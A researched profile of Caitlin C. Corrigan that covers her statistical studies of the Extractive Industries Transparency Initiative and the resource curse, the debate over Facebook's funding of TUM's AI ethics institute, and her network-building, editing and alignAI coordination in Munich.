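# Caitlin C. Corrigan: from natural-resource governance research to AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich

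## Her training and posts

Caitlin C. Corrigan is a scholar of public and international affairs. Her early research examined whether countries that depend on oil, gas and mining do better, and their governments behave better, when companies and governments publish their payments to each other. In 2019 she became executive director of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The institute draws up ethical guidelines for the AI industry.

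### Pittsburgh and Southern Africa

Corrigan holds a PhD in Public and International Affairs from the University of Pittsburgh, according to her IEAI profile, *Caitlin Corrigan, Ph.D*. Her institute biographies do not give the year of the doctorate, the dissertation's title, the supervisor or any earlier degree. She also worked at Pittsburgh as a research associate and instructor, according to *Caitlin Corrigan*, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) author page for her blog post of 25 April 2017 about the effects of joining the initiative. The EITI is a voluntary international scheme, begun in 2002, in which companies publish what they pay governments for oil, gas and minerals and governments publish what they receive.

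Her work on such schemes starts from the resource curse, the observation that many countries rich in oil, gas or minerals have slower growth and worse government than their wealth would suggest. One of several mechanisms researchers have proposed involves the exchange rate. When a country begins to export a lot of oil, foreign buyers need its currency, which rises in value. A local factory that exports chairs has the same costs as before, but its chairs now cost foreign customers more, while imported chairs become cheaper at home. The factory shrinks, and the country depends more on oil. *The Economist* named this "Dutch disease" in 1977, after the decline of Dutch manufacturing that followed the discovery of the Groningen gas field in 1959.

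Another mechanism is political. A state that depends on taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, and those people want to know where the money went. A state that depends on payments from a few oil or mining companies needs its citizens' consent much less, and officials can waste or steal the money more easily when nobody outside knows how much came in. Publishing the payments might help by giving citizens a figure to ask about, though it doesn't fix an overvalued currency.

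The resource curse is a disputed tendency. Norway and Botswana are the usual counter-examples, and many researchers now think the harm depends on conditions such as the quality of a country's institutions before oil or diamonds were found. Studies also often measure resource wealth as a share of exports or national income, which is high wherever the rest of the economy is weak. Bad government may therefore cause dependence on resources, rather than result from it.

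Corrigan also did field research in Southern Africa on natural resource management, community development and corporate social responsibility (CSR), according to IEAI, which gives no dates. CSR is what a company does for communities and the environment beyond its legal duties. A standard example is a mine building a clinic for the nearest town. This kind of research examines the resource curse in much more local detail than national statistics allow.

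She has also consulted for local and international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) through her own group, the Research Group for Sustainable Impacts. The group has built data collection and evaluation systems, analysed statistics and written policy reports. An evaluation system sets out what to count, whom to ask and what to compare the answers with, so that an NGO can find out whether its programme had any effect. Her biographies do not list the group's clients or founding date.

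Much of this experience was managerial. Her biography in IEAI's *Thinking about Ethical Use of AI in the Military* (2025), a notice for a panel discussion, lists more than ten years of designing research, managing projects and coordinating funding proposals. A new institute needs these skills whatever its subject, and they probably explain her move to Munich at least as well as any prior work on AI. Neither biography mentions AI research from before 2019.

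### The institute in Munich

Facebook announced on 20 January 2019 that it would help create the institute, as reported in DW's *Facebook funds AI ethics center in Munich* (2019). TUM placed the institute within its Munich Center for Technology in Society, a centre for social research on technology founded in 2012. Facebook's gift would speed up the university's existing plan to bring philosophy, sociology and political science into the training of engineers, according to TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

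The Bavarian science ministry gave more detail that week in reply to Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the state parliament. Its answer, in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), says the institute's tasks include writing guidelines on ethical questions of AI for society, industry and lawmakers. The parent centre then had 58 academic staff and four professorships. The university intended to add researchers and a managing director for the new institute, but the details were still open. Corrigan's post seems to be that of the managing director, under an English title.

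Christoph Lütge held the separate post of institute director. He studied business informatics and philosophy and took his doctorate at Braunschweig in 1999, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lütge*. He has held the university's chair in business ethics since 2010. By the time of the announcement, he had joined the German government's ethics commission on autonomous driving.

The institute officially opened in autumn 2019; the newspaper reports in IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads* are dated 7 October. Dorothee Bär, the federal government's commissioner for digital affairs, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, gave keynote speeches. The institute presented its first projects the same day, on subjects from AI in autonomous vehicles to regulation, according to IEAI's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence officially opened*.

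Corrigan oversaw the research agenda from that opening onward. As executive director, she developed and coordinated all of the institute's research and administration, and built up its network of outside partners. She also led several projects as principal investigator, edited the institute's series of research briefs and co-founded the Responsible AI Network – Africa (RAIN-Africa). She did not sit on the selection committee that decides on research projects. Under the rules in IEAI's *Governance*, its members are three TUM professors: Lütge, the sociologist of science Sabine Maasen and the governance scholar Eugenia Conceição-Heldt.

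### Facebook's money

The grant was $7.5 million over five years. Quiñonero Candela (2019), Facebook's director of applied machine learning, called it initial funding in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* and said the institute would look for other backers. TUM gave the amount as 6.5 million euros and called it a donation without conditions.

Criticism began within two days, some of it about the choice of research questions. Quiñonero Candela had written that Facebook looked forward to giving "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them more "actionable and impactful". Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence...*, pointed out that the proposal is one of the most influential stages of research. A sponsor who comments at that stage may keep an awkward study from starting,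 which leaves no findings to suppress later.

A university spokesperson told Williams that researchers could ignore the company's advice and that Facebook would not sit on any advisory board. Lütge said he had it in writing that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). The governance rules partly support him. The selection committee has no company member. An international advisory board evaluates the institute's work and makes recommendations, and its listed members include an auxiliary bishop, a human rights specialist from Warsaw and the head of Intel Germany, but nobody from Facebook. IEAI's *Statement of Integrity* adds that the institute strictly follows all of TUM's codes of conduct. These arrangements keep the company out of decisions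 on individual projects, but they are a weaker outside check on the institute itself, because its own director sits on the committee and the board can only advise.

Dependence on a single funder is a harder problem because it can influence research without anyone giving an instruction. Williams recalled that in 2017 a Google-funded think tank in Washington parted with a team after a senior member praised a European Union fine against Google. Researchers who remember such a case may censor themselves. Lütge replied that the Facebook money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not for permanent professorships. The institute would then have less need of a second grant and less reason to avoid annoying the donor.

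That reply assumes the first grant was safe, which it may not have been. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the agreement let Facebook stop paying at any time after a first instalment of $1.5 million, without giving a reason. It also named Lütge as head of the institute and required Facebook's written approval for anyone else. The article cites the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, where Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen, had written about the contract. This evidence is second-hand and should be treated with some caution. If it is right, four fifths of the money depended on Facebook's continued goodwill, and the grant was "free of conditions" as to research topics but not as to the choice of director.

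Osgyan asked the state government in July 2019 for the wording of the contract. The ministry answered that it did not have the exact text, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It still ruled out any influence by Facebook, but it based this on what TUM had told it, the planned advisory board and the university's codes for fundraising and research, so its assurance adds little to the university's own.

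Other critics focused less on the research than on what Facebook gained by funding it. Julia Powles, a scholar of technology law at the University of Western Australia, told Williams that some of the most challenging ethical problems in AI lay "directly with Facebook". She called it "smart strategy" for the company to fund research that helps insulate its business model. In *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, the German digital-rights outlet Netzpolitik judged the grant successful marketing. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to hold off regulation by claiming to act ethically, but said she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, thought it legitimate for industry to pay for ethics research, but not as "absolution" for its own responsibilities.

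No governance rule can meet this objection, because the more independent the institute is, the more it helps Facebook's reputation. Lütge did not really contest this. He told Times Higher Education that a gain in reputation for the company was acceptable if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people, and he warned that Facebook could not simply hand over the money and ignore the findings. The disagreement is therefore about whether the research is worth the publicity, which depends on what the institute went on to produce. Powles, Dignum and Chatila all spoke months before it opened, so they could not point to a project that the company had distorted.

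The institute did find other money. IEAI's list of past and current supporters and partners includes Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021), Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re, the German research ministry and the European Union's research programme. TUM and the Bavarian government also contribute. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much the institute still relied on Meta, or for how long. The original five years would have ended around 2024.

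Corrigan does not appear in the 2019 dispute. Lütge, the university and Facebook replied, and her biographies contain no statement on company funding.

### Her departure

Corrigan was still executive director when she took part in the panel on military AI on 24 September 2025, and IEAI still listed her in the post in March 2026. By 25 August 2026, IEAI had published an introduction to a video interview with her that called her its former executive director and the former coordinator of alignAI, an international project on responsible and human-aligned AI. Searches turned up no departure date, successor or new post.

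## Her studies of transparency in oil, gas and mining

Before her move to Munich, Corrigan published two statistical studies, in 2014 and 2017, of whether the resource curse does less damage in countries that join the EITI. In both, she found that incomes held up better in member countries but found no clear improvement in corruption, even though the scheme is supposed to work by making theft harder.

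### How the EITI works

A government first commits publicly to the scheme. It draws up a work plan and sets up a group of representatives from government, companies and civil society (citizens' organisations independent of the state) to oversee the rest of the process. Once these are in place, the country can become a "candidate".

An independent administrator then compares the payments that companies report with the receipts that the government reports. If a company reports a larger royalty than the ministry recorded, someone has to explain the gap. The country publishes the figures with an outline of its laws and tax rules for the industry. After an outside check called validation, the EITI's board decides whether the country has met every requirement and counts as "compliant".

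Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) point out in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* that Azerbaijan and Ghana each needed four years to get from the first promise to candidacy. Fenton Villar (2021), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, puts the average at 17 months, and reports that compliance took another four years. A country could therefore belong to the scheme for more than five years before it met the rules. The EITI tightened validation in 2016, with deadlines and the threat of expulsion.

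Disclosure should help in a series of steps. Once citizens know how much money came in, officials who skim off revenue are more likely to get caught, so fewer of them try. More money then reaches the public budget, and some of it pays for roads, power and schools that raise incomes. Corrigan put this briefly in her 2017 summary for the EITI, writing that better-informed citizens will hold their leaders to account. Membership could also raise incomes without citizens' involvement, because foreign donors and investors may take it as a sign that a government means to reform, and send more money.

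The first route sometimes works. Reporting in Nigeria uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties, according to Fenton Villar, and Papyrakis and his co-authors credit the scheme with the recovery of almost half a billion dollars there. But people don't steal only from payments to the state. If a company gets a low royalty rate through bribery and then pays that rate in full, the two sets of books will still match. Money can also disappear after it reaches the treasury, and the early EITI rules hardly covered spending. Since 2016 the EITI has added rules on how governments distribute revenues, on environmental payments and on who really owns the companies. It last updated its Standard in 2023, and Oxfam America expects no substantial revision before 2028.

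Disclosure can also fail to bring accountability at the stage where citizens are meant to use it. Fenton Villar lists complaints that the reports are too technical for the public, that governments can pick friendly members for the oversight group, and that some civil society representatives were invited too late to affect the agenda. Even if a readable report shows a clear irregularity, nothing changes unless a prosecutor, auditor or parliament acts on it, and some governments have ignored the auditors' recommendations.

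### The 2014 and 2017 papers

Corrigan (2014), in *Breaking the resource curse*, carried out a panel study, which follows the same units, here countries, over several years. It covered about 200 countries, with data up to 2009. A plain comparison of members with non-members would have told her little, because many members joined with serious problems. She examined instead whether resource wealth did less harm in member countries. The usual way to write such a question is

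outcome = a + b × resources + c × membership + d × (resources × membership) + other factors

where membership is 1 for a member and 0 for everyone else. In a non-member, the terms with c and d disappear, and one more unit of resources changes the outcome by b. In a member it changes the outcome by b + d. The resource curse means that b is negative, and a positive d means that membership softens it.

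As an invented example, suppose each percentage point of the economy that comes from oil lowers income per person by $20 in non-members (b = −20), d is +8 and c is zero. A country with 30% of its economy in oil then loses $600 per person outside the scheme and $360 inside it, so it gains $240 per person by joining. A country with 5% gains only $40. An average over both countries would hide this difference, so Corrigan made the effect of membership depend on resources.

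She found that in EITI countries, resource wealth did less harm to GDP per capita, to the government's capacity to make and carry out sound policies, and to the rule of law. Membership had little effect on democracy, political stability or corruption.

The timing makes the favourable findings hard to attribute to disclosure. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such research, lists 26 countries under the 2014 paper, apparently the members she studied. The EITI began in 2002, and countries took more than five years to move from commitment to compliance, so few of the 26 can have completed the process by 2009. Any gains up to that point came before most members had published much. Gains that early could reflect confidence among donors and investors, or reforms a government had already begun. Corrigan wrote only of "early indications" and recommended a similar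 study in five to ten years.

Corrigan then published her own study, *The effects of increased revenue transparency in the extractives sector* (2017). It covers 1997/98 to 2014, and the catalogue's entry lists 39 countries. The paper grew out of a study she submitted in spring 2016 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was then working on disclosure rules for extractive companies under the Dodd-Frank Act.

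This time she used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time. It subtracts a country's average from its figure for each year, which removes unchanging differences between countries such as Nigeria and Norway, including climate, colonial history and traits that no data set records. She could then estimate whether Nigeria did better as a member than before, relative to how non-members changed over the same years.

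Joining had a positive and statistically significant effect on GDP per capita, again conditional on resource dependence. "Significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, not that the effect is large. Corrigan found no significant improvement in the control of corruption.

She offered two explanations in her summary for the EITI. Perceptions of corruption may be too hard to measure accurately over a short period. Alternatively, the scheme may not be meaningfully reducing corruption, because it neglects government spending, accepts low reporting standards or fails to involve civil society. In that case, she wrote, more foreign aid or investment may better explain the economic gains.

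This concession affects Corrigan's conclusion that the economic benefits matter both to resource-rich countries thinking of joining and to importing countries, such as the United States, thinking of regulating their companies. If the money comes from donors and investors who are impressed when a government joins, the conclusion follows only for resource-rich countries. An American rule that makes oil companies publish their payments doesn't send the same signal about the government that receives them, so it has to work through citizens and lower corruption, where she found no effect.

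### Why countries join

Fixed effects cannot control for country traits that change over time. For example, a newly elected reforming government might join the EITI, clean up the customs service and appoint better judges in the same two years. If incomes and the rule of law then improved, a statistical model could attribute the effects of the other reforms to the EITI. This is the problem of self-selection. *An analysis of the extractive industry transparency initiative implementation process* notes that, with a few exceptions, evaluations do not fully consider why some countries join and others do not.

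Corrupt governments also have a reason to join. According to *The Transparency Paradox*, governments sign up because they worry about their reputation with international donors and expect more aid in return. That would produce the pattern Corrigan found in 2017, with higher incomes but no change in corruption. Reformers in the sample make the scheme look better than it is, but governments that join for show may make it look worse, at least on corruption, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

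Controlling for aid and investment doesn't solve the problem either because, as Fenton Villar points out, both may be causes and results of joining. Holding aid constant would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, but leaving it out would leave the original bias. Papyrakis and his co-authors checked whether a country's earlier level of corruption predicted that it would join, and found that it didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, but a very corrupt country can have a new government that wants change.

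### The dispute over corruption

Papyrakis and his co-authors were more optimistic than Corrigan. They argued that long historical processes determine a country's level of corruption, so a young scheme could hardly close the gap between countries. They therefore considered yearly changes a better test, and measured them from 2002 to 2011 with Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which then ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores for less corrupt countries.

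In their simplest model, b was −0.147 and d was 0.160, so mineral wealth made corruption worse and a commitment to the EITI cancelled the damage. Once they took account of income and growth, the commitment cancelled about three quarters of the damage. For countries that had at least become candidates, d rose to 0.225, more than offsetting the harm. For compliant countries, d was only 0.049, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though few countries were compliant by 2011.

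The size of the effect needs correcting. The paper treats −0.147 as the yearly fall in the index for each percentage point of GDP that comes from minerals. A country with half its GDP in minerals would then lose over 7 points a year on a ten-point scale, yet the largest yearly fall in the data is 1.1. The figures make sense if the mineral share was measured from 0 to 1, in which case that country would lose about 0.07 points a year. Membership may well protect against this loss, but the loss is small.

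Two choices of method also helped produce the favourable result. Papyrakis and his co-authors left out the separate membership term (c in the equation above) because it moved so closely with the combined term that the model could barely separate their effects. Without c, if members were becoming less corrupt for reasons unrelated to minerals, d would include some of that improvement. They also preferred random effects to fixed effects. Random effects draw on differences between countries as well as changes within them, which helps when mineral dependence hardly changes from one year to the next. They cite Corrigan's earlier work as a warning, because democracy and GDP per capita lost all statistical significance there without random effects. But random effects assume that a country's lasting traits are unrelated to its mineral dependence or its decision to join, which is hard to believe.

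Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, found much less benefit. They used World Bank data from 1996 to 2014 to study the first 16 compliant countries. On most measures, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries. Cook (2016), in *How Effective Is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative?*, reported that corruption, political stability and the rule of law improved at similar rates in the two groups. This conflicts with Corrigan's favourable finding on the rule of law and with the claims about corruption. The team blamed the scheme's limited mandate, its voluntary nature, resistance from those involved and its dependence on a strong civil society. One team member, Thijs Van de Graaf, urged caution about the results in Hakner (2016), *Transparency is not a panacea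 for the resource curse, new study finds*. Caution seems right, because some countries took years to become compliant, which left little time to observe the effects.

Sovacool's own follow-up was more favourable to the scheme in some respects. It compared the first 12 candidate countries with the median of 218 countries since 2000, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study evaluates global effectiveness of the extractive industries transparency initiative* (2020). The EITI countries did better on the rule of law and control of corruption but worse on political stability and government effectiveness. The reported sizes of the changes are doubtful because World Bank governance scores run from −2.5 to 2.5, so even a small drop from −0.1 to −0.3 counts as a fall of 200%. Political stability reportedly fell by 235% in EITI countries. The median country is also a poor guide to how these 12 would have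 fared outside the scheme.

Fenton Villar thought researchers had been using the wrong measure of corruption. The World Bank warns against comparing its corruption scores across years because the scale changes annually. He instead used the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 110 questions from 17 international surveys and allows better comparisons over time. He then compared changes in members' and non-members' scores, giving more weight to non-members that had resembled the members at the start. Members improved significantly more, and the evidence was strongest for compliant countries. This is more consistent than the earlier results with the idea that disclosure matters, since compliant countries have met the disclosure rules. However, the weighting only accounts for differences that researchers can observe at the start, so it can't account for a reforming government that takes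 office later.

Studies that use a better measure of corruption still disagree. *Transparently corrupt?*, a conference paper, also uses an index that is comparable over time and compares changes between the two groups. It reports no fall in corruption after countries join, and a rise in low-income autocracies. Studies of single countries are just as mixed. Fenton Villar recounts that perceptions of corruption improved in Zambia after it committed to the EITI and improved marginally in Trinidad and Tobago, but not in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru. Each of those studies compared the country with a weighted combination of non-members built to resemble it.

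All of these measures rest at least partly on what people believe about corruption. If a report exposes billions in missing royalties, the public may conclude that its government is more corrupt than it had thought, and the country's score would get worse even though the transparency scheme had done its job. *Which Transparency Matters?*, which covers 2006 to 2013, found an immediate improvement in published economic data among members but no visible effect on perceived corruption. Membership therefore seems to improve publication. On the effects that are supposed to follow, Corrigan's cautious finding on corruption still looks like the best reading of the evidence, because the favourable results change so much with the index and the comparison group.

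### Income and investment

Other research gives more support to her finding on income. CERDI (2024), a development research centre in Clermont-Ferrand, reported positive effects on economic growth one and two years after countries joined the EITI, and again after the fifth and sixth years. The first gains came very early for a process that works through informed citizens, so donors and investors explain them more easily. *Does transparency pay?* follows 71 resource-rich countries from 1995 to 2019 and concludes that the EITI reduces the harm that natural resources do to financial development, which is the same pattern Corrigan found for income.

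Direct evidence on investors is weaker. The German development ministry's *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026) runs a separate regression for each of 55 countries, using about 15 yearly observations per country on average. Foreign investment was significantly higher during EITI membership in six countries, including Nigeria and Guyana, and significantly lower in two, Armenia and Suriname. Most of the other results were positive but could easily be due to chance. Two of the six countries with higher investment, Kazakhstan and Guatemala, are now suspended from the EITI.

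This design is weaker than Corrigan's because it compares a country's years of membership only with its other years. Without non-members for comparison, a general rise in investment would count in the EITI's favour. The study acknowledges that broader reforms may explain the improvements. It is also inconsistent about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reporting a highly significant rise in investment in one chapter and no significant gain from the country's mining reforms in another. The interviews are more useful for understanding why disclosure so often fails to bring change. In Zambia, civil society used EITI data to challenge how state-owned companies were run, and officials followed up on some findings. In Congo, weak follow-up limited the effect on corruption. Only four people were interviewed in Zambia and two in Congo, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

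Elfenbein and Pasipanodya (2025), in *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries*, studied companies instead of countries. Firms that endorsed the EITI at first became less competitive in corrupt markets. They then lobbied for mandatory disclosure and gained a substantial advantage once the rules applied to everyone. This supports the kind of regulation that Corrigan wrote to the American regulator about, though for a different reason from hers. Binding rules remove the advantage that firms can gain over their rivals by staying out of a voluntary scheme.

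Corrigan studied company behaviour more directly in her Southern African fieldwork on CSR.

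## Her collaborations at the Munich institute

In Munich, Corrigan worked mostly as an organiser and editor. She helped start a research network, edited a book and an online reference work, and coordinated a doctoral programme. Her collaborators wrote most of the resulting text, so it is better evidence of what she chose to support than of what she thinks.

### RAIN-Africa

Corrigan founded RAIN-Africa in 2020 with Lütge, the TUM doctoral student Laud Ammah and Jerry John Kponyo, a professor at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Ghana, according to TUM's research magazine, Faszination Forschung (2023). IEAI's *Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa)* justifies a separate African network on the grounds that the same technology can have different effects where culture, politics or the environment differ. Corrigan said the founders wanted emerging researchers to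 "discuss and build joint projects" on the ethical and social problems of AI, especially those affecting Africa's sustainable development.

In its first year the network held a kick-off event in Ghana and four online workshops, on subjects such as food production, health and university teaching. IEAI counted 25 speakers from 13 countries and more than 150 participants. The network also recruited ten country representatives and gained two partners, the Makerere AI Lab in Uganda and FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ.

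Corrigan stayed involved after the launch. In April 2022, she and Kponyo moderated a workshop where researchers from Ghana, Uganda and Burkina Faso presented their work, KNUST reported. She also joined a German UNESCO Commission panel on how German and European funders could better support ethical AI in Africa. According to IEAI, the discussion focused on flexible funding and lasting partnerships.

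According to KNUST, Kponyo has called the network a successful example of German-Ghanaian cooperation, but he helped found it. Attendance figures are also a poor guide to whether the joint projects Corrigan hoped for happened. The network's clearest lasting result is a book.

### The book on teaching AI ethics

Corrigan, Simon Atuah Asakipaam, Kponyo and Lütge edited *AI Ethics in Higher Education* (2023), a short open-access book about how universities, mainly in Africa, can teach ethics to future AI developers. Corrigan wrote none of its seven chapters.

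In the introduction, Abraham Kuuku Sam and Philipp Olbrich of GIZ make the main argument, that developers' knowledge, values and assumptions become part of what they build. For example, facial recognition software from leading American companies worked better on white and male faces, and its developers were mostly white men. If the police use such software, its mistakes can lead them to accuse innocent people.

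International principles don't prevent this by themselves. The principles the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019 include transparency and accountability, but these can be interpreted in many ways, so someone has to turn them into decisions about data and design. Sam and Olbrich point to an Indian handbook that GIZ's own programme helped to produce. It replaces "transparency" with questions a programmer can answer, such as whether she knows where her training data came from. Many of today's students will make these decisions in a few years, so universities can teach them before they build anything.

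This is a good argument for teaching ethics, but it doesn't show that teaching will change much. Sam and Olbrich themselves say that businesses, regulators, users and politicians also shape AI. A graduate may recognise that a dataset is biased and still have a manager who wants to release the product next week. The argument is stronger for small start-ups, where the person who writes the code may also decide what to sell.

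Patrick McSharry of Carnegie Mellon University Africa in Rwanda makes the most detailed teaching proposal. He gives students short, realistic stories in which an AI system helps some people and may harm others. In one, Sandra, a data science student, is running out of money when her bank texts her a loan offer. The bank's AI system has already approved her based on her account activity, degree course and grades. Her friend John has waited over a month for an answer to a paper application at another bank, and decides to switch banks.

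Students then discuss questions such as who benefits, who might lose, whether the bank may use the data and whether anyone can easily understand the system. The story is useful because nothing obviously goes wrong. Sandra is happy and the bank makes more money, so students have to think about people who don't appear in it, such as a student with poor grades who would have repaid the loan. McSharry reports that the method worked well in his classes and in policy workshops, but he doesn't compare students who did the exercise with students who didn't.

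McSharry also asked 70 engineering and IT students in Africa and the United States which part of trustworthy AI mattered most. Robustness got 47% of the answers, ethics 36% and lawfulness 17%. He takes this as a sign that engineers leave ethics to others. That seems too strong, since the students could choose only one answer and more than a third chose ethics. An engineer might also put robustness first because a medical system that fails will hurt people.

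Another proposal is to teach with local projects from African AI labs. Students who learn only from American cases may miss ways that AI systems fail users elsewhere. For example, young Kenyans seeking advice on sexual health preferred a chatbot to a human adviser because it was confidential, but chatbots built on American English didn't recognise their slang, and frustrated users engaged with them less. A system for farmers can have a similar problem if its data come from large farms and its users have small ones.

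The obstacles are partly bureaucratic. A national commission sets minimum standards that Nigerian universities must follow, and these include AI but do not require AI ethics. A new programme needs approval from the commission and then from the university's senate, and lecturers have little reason to add material that the approved curriculum leaves out. The chapter on Nigeria proposes adding ethics to the standards and creating separate courses, but reports a shortage of people who could teach them.

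A survey of staff at 12 universities in six African countries found similar gaps. The universities that taught AI ethics often did so within research methods courses, with few practical projects, and no university reported a research paper on the subject. The researchers chose universities that were already active in African data science networks, so the typical university probably teaches even less. It isn't known whether any university has changed its courses because of the book.

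### The AI & Human Rights Index

Corrigan is also one of nine editors of the *AI & Human Rights Index*, an online reference work from the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University. It covers how AI can violate or advance human rights. The editors want to show which existing laws apply to AI and where countries need new ones.

Each entry is meant to connect a right to the treaties that protect it, the ethical principles that might fill gaps in the law, and the parts of society responsible for upholding it. It should also cover AI's good and bad effects and the people most at risk. For example, an invented entry on the presumption of innocence could begin with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects it. The entry could then describe a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, name the courts as responsible, and explain why a judge shouldn't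 treat a high score as evidence of guilt. It might also describe how AI could help lawyers find evidence that clears a suspect.

The contents list has 87 topics in 14 groups. Some, such as freedom from torture, have been in binding treaties for decades, while others, such as protection from AI manipulation and misinformation, are closer to proposals. Listing them together could mislead readers about what a court would enforce today, unless each entry is clear about which law, if any, protects the right.

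According to the *Editors' Desk* of the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University, entries go through five stages. Researchers first collect material, partly by using AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to search large amounts of legal text. Editors then prepare an article and check its citations against the original sources. At least two outside experts review the article, and the editors revise it before publishing it. The lab strongly recommends that the public cite only articles that have reached the last stage.

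Progress seems slow. According to the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University, the opening entry, on AI and human rights in general, was still at the research stage in November 2026 and had no reviewer. It contained no article, only a notice to return later. The entry lists Corrigan as one of five editors and Nathan C. Walker, who leads the lab, as the contributor.

The index also has a political purpose. Its editors hope its examples of harm will support a proposal for a binding United Nations convention, which came out of a July 2024 summit in Munich where more than 50 experts met to discuss AI and human rights. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, likewise argued for a comprehensive framework under international law. Corrigan was one of that paper's two editors, so she presumably supports the aim, but its many contributors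 make it hard to attribute any particular argument to her. A convention would bind only the countries that ratified it, which might not include those where the largest AI companies are based.

### alignAI

In alignAI, Corrigan coordinated a network of 17 doctoral candidates who study how to make large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit human values. The European Union funds the project through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for training researchers. It allocated more than €3.5 million to five partners for 13 of the candidates, according to IEAI's *New doctoral positions announced*. The partners are TUM, the technical universities of Eindhoven and Denmark, the Technion in Israel and the Danish capital region. Two Swiss institutions, EPFL and Idiap, took on the other four candidates, and four companies also take part.

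According to IEAI's *alignAI*, "alignment" involves identifying the relevant human values and finding methods to make the models respect them. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean that a system does what its developers intended. A chatbot that followed its developer's instructions perfectly but treated some of its users unfairly would be aligned in the narrow sense but not in alignAI's.

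The project prioritizes fairness and explainability. Fairness includes equal access to AI and equal effects from its decisions. Explainability is the degree to which people affected by an AI system can be told why it gave a particular output. For example, if an AI news assistant leaves out an important story, an auditor should be able to find out why. This is difficult with language models because they can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

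Nine of the candidates work on education, mental health or news, and the other eight study questions common to all three areas. The project pairs people from the social sciences and humanities with people from technical fields. Without this pairing, an ethicist may propose a rule that nobody can program, or an engineer may measure something that users don't care about.

Corrigan presented the project at its launch in Munich in May 2025 and moderated a panel on whose values the models should follow. According to IEAI's *Kickstarting Responsible AI*, the panel concluded that values depend on context and aren't universal, and that a trustworthy model must sometimes admit that it doesn't know. The dependence on context makes the project's task harder. For example, a parent might want to know everything about a teenager's mental illness while the teenager wants privacy. Both wishes reflect ordinary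 human values, and a chatbot can't satisfy both. Involving families in the design, as the project intends, would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide whose wish prevails.

An exercise that week showed how a technical setting can contain such a decision. The candidates had to plan an AI system that screens calls to a child abuse hotline. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 calls concern a child in danger. A cautious system might flag 40 calls and be right about 30, missing 20 children. A more aggressive one might flag 200 and be right about 45, missing only 5 children but wrongly putting 155 families under suspicion. Better engineering can improve both results, but someone still has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable to find one more child.

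The project is due to end in August 2028, according to Idiap's *ALIGNAI*, so it is too early to judge its effect on AI models. IEAI now lists Lütge and Auxane Boch, who presented the project with Corrigan at the launch, as its leaders.

### The military panel and the research briefs

Corrigan's fellow panellists at the September 2025 discussion of military AI were David Barnes and Lance Lindauer. Barnes, a retired US Army brigadier general, had been chief AI ethics officer at the Army's AI Integration Center. Lindauer co-founded a Pittsburgh organisation for responsible technology and had spent nearly a decade at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. IEAI's announcement lists questions for discussion about autonomous decision-making, uncertain regulation and technology with both civilian and military uses, but there is no published record of what Corrigan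 said about them.

Corrigan edited research briefs that present questions in AI ethics to a wider audience. For *AI Ethics* (2020), which marked IEAI's first anniversary, 19 experts answered six questions about why the field matters and what it overlooks. Many of them thought that policymakers know too little about the technology and that general principles are still far from usable for developers. The brief concludes that universities should include AI ethics in the core curricula for engineers and social scientists, which is also the main recommendation of the 2023 book.

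The agreement among the experts is weak evidence because the institute had asked its own project leaders, partners and guest speakers, who were unlikely to say that AI ethics doesn't matter. A survey of engineers at companies would have been a better test of whether the field's advice is useful. A later brief in the series, from 2022, covered AI in mining, the industry Corrigan had studied before she came to Munich.

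## Her work on AI in mining

Corrigan returned to studying mining at TUM as one of three lead researchers on a project about AI in the extractive industries. The others were Svetlana Ikonnikova of the School of Management and Walter Timo de Vries of the engineering school. Mining companies were already using AI to raise output and profit. According to IEAI's *The Potential for AI in the Extractive Industries to Promote Multi-objective Optimization*, people had overlooked AI's potential for multi-objective optimization, which means choosing a plan by several goals at once, such as making a profit, limiting environmental harm and benefiting communities.

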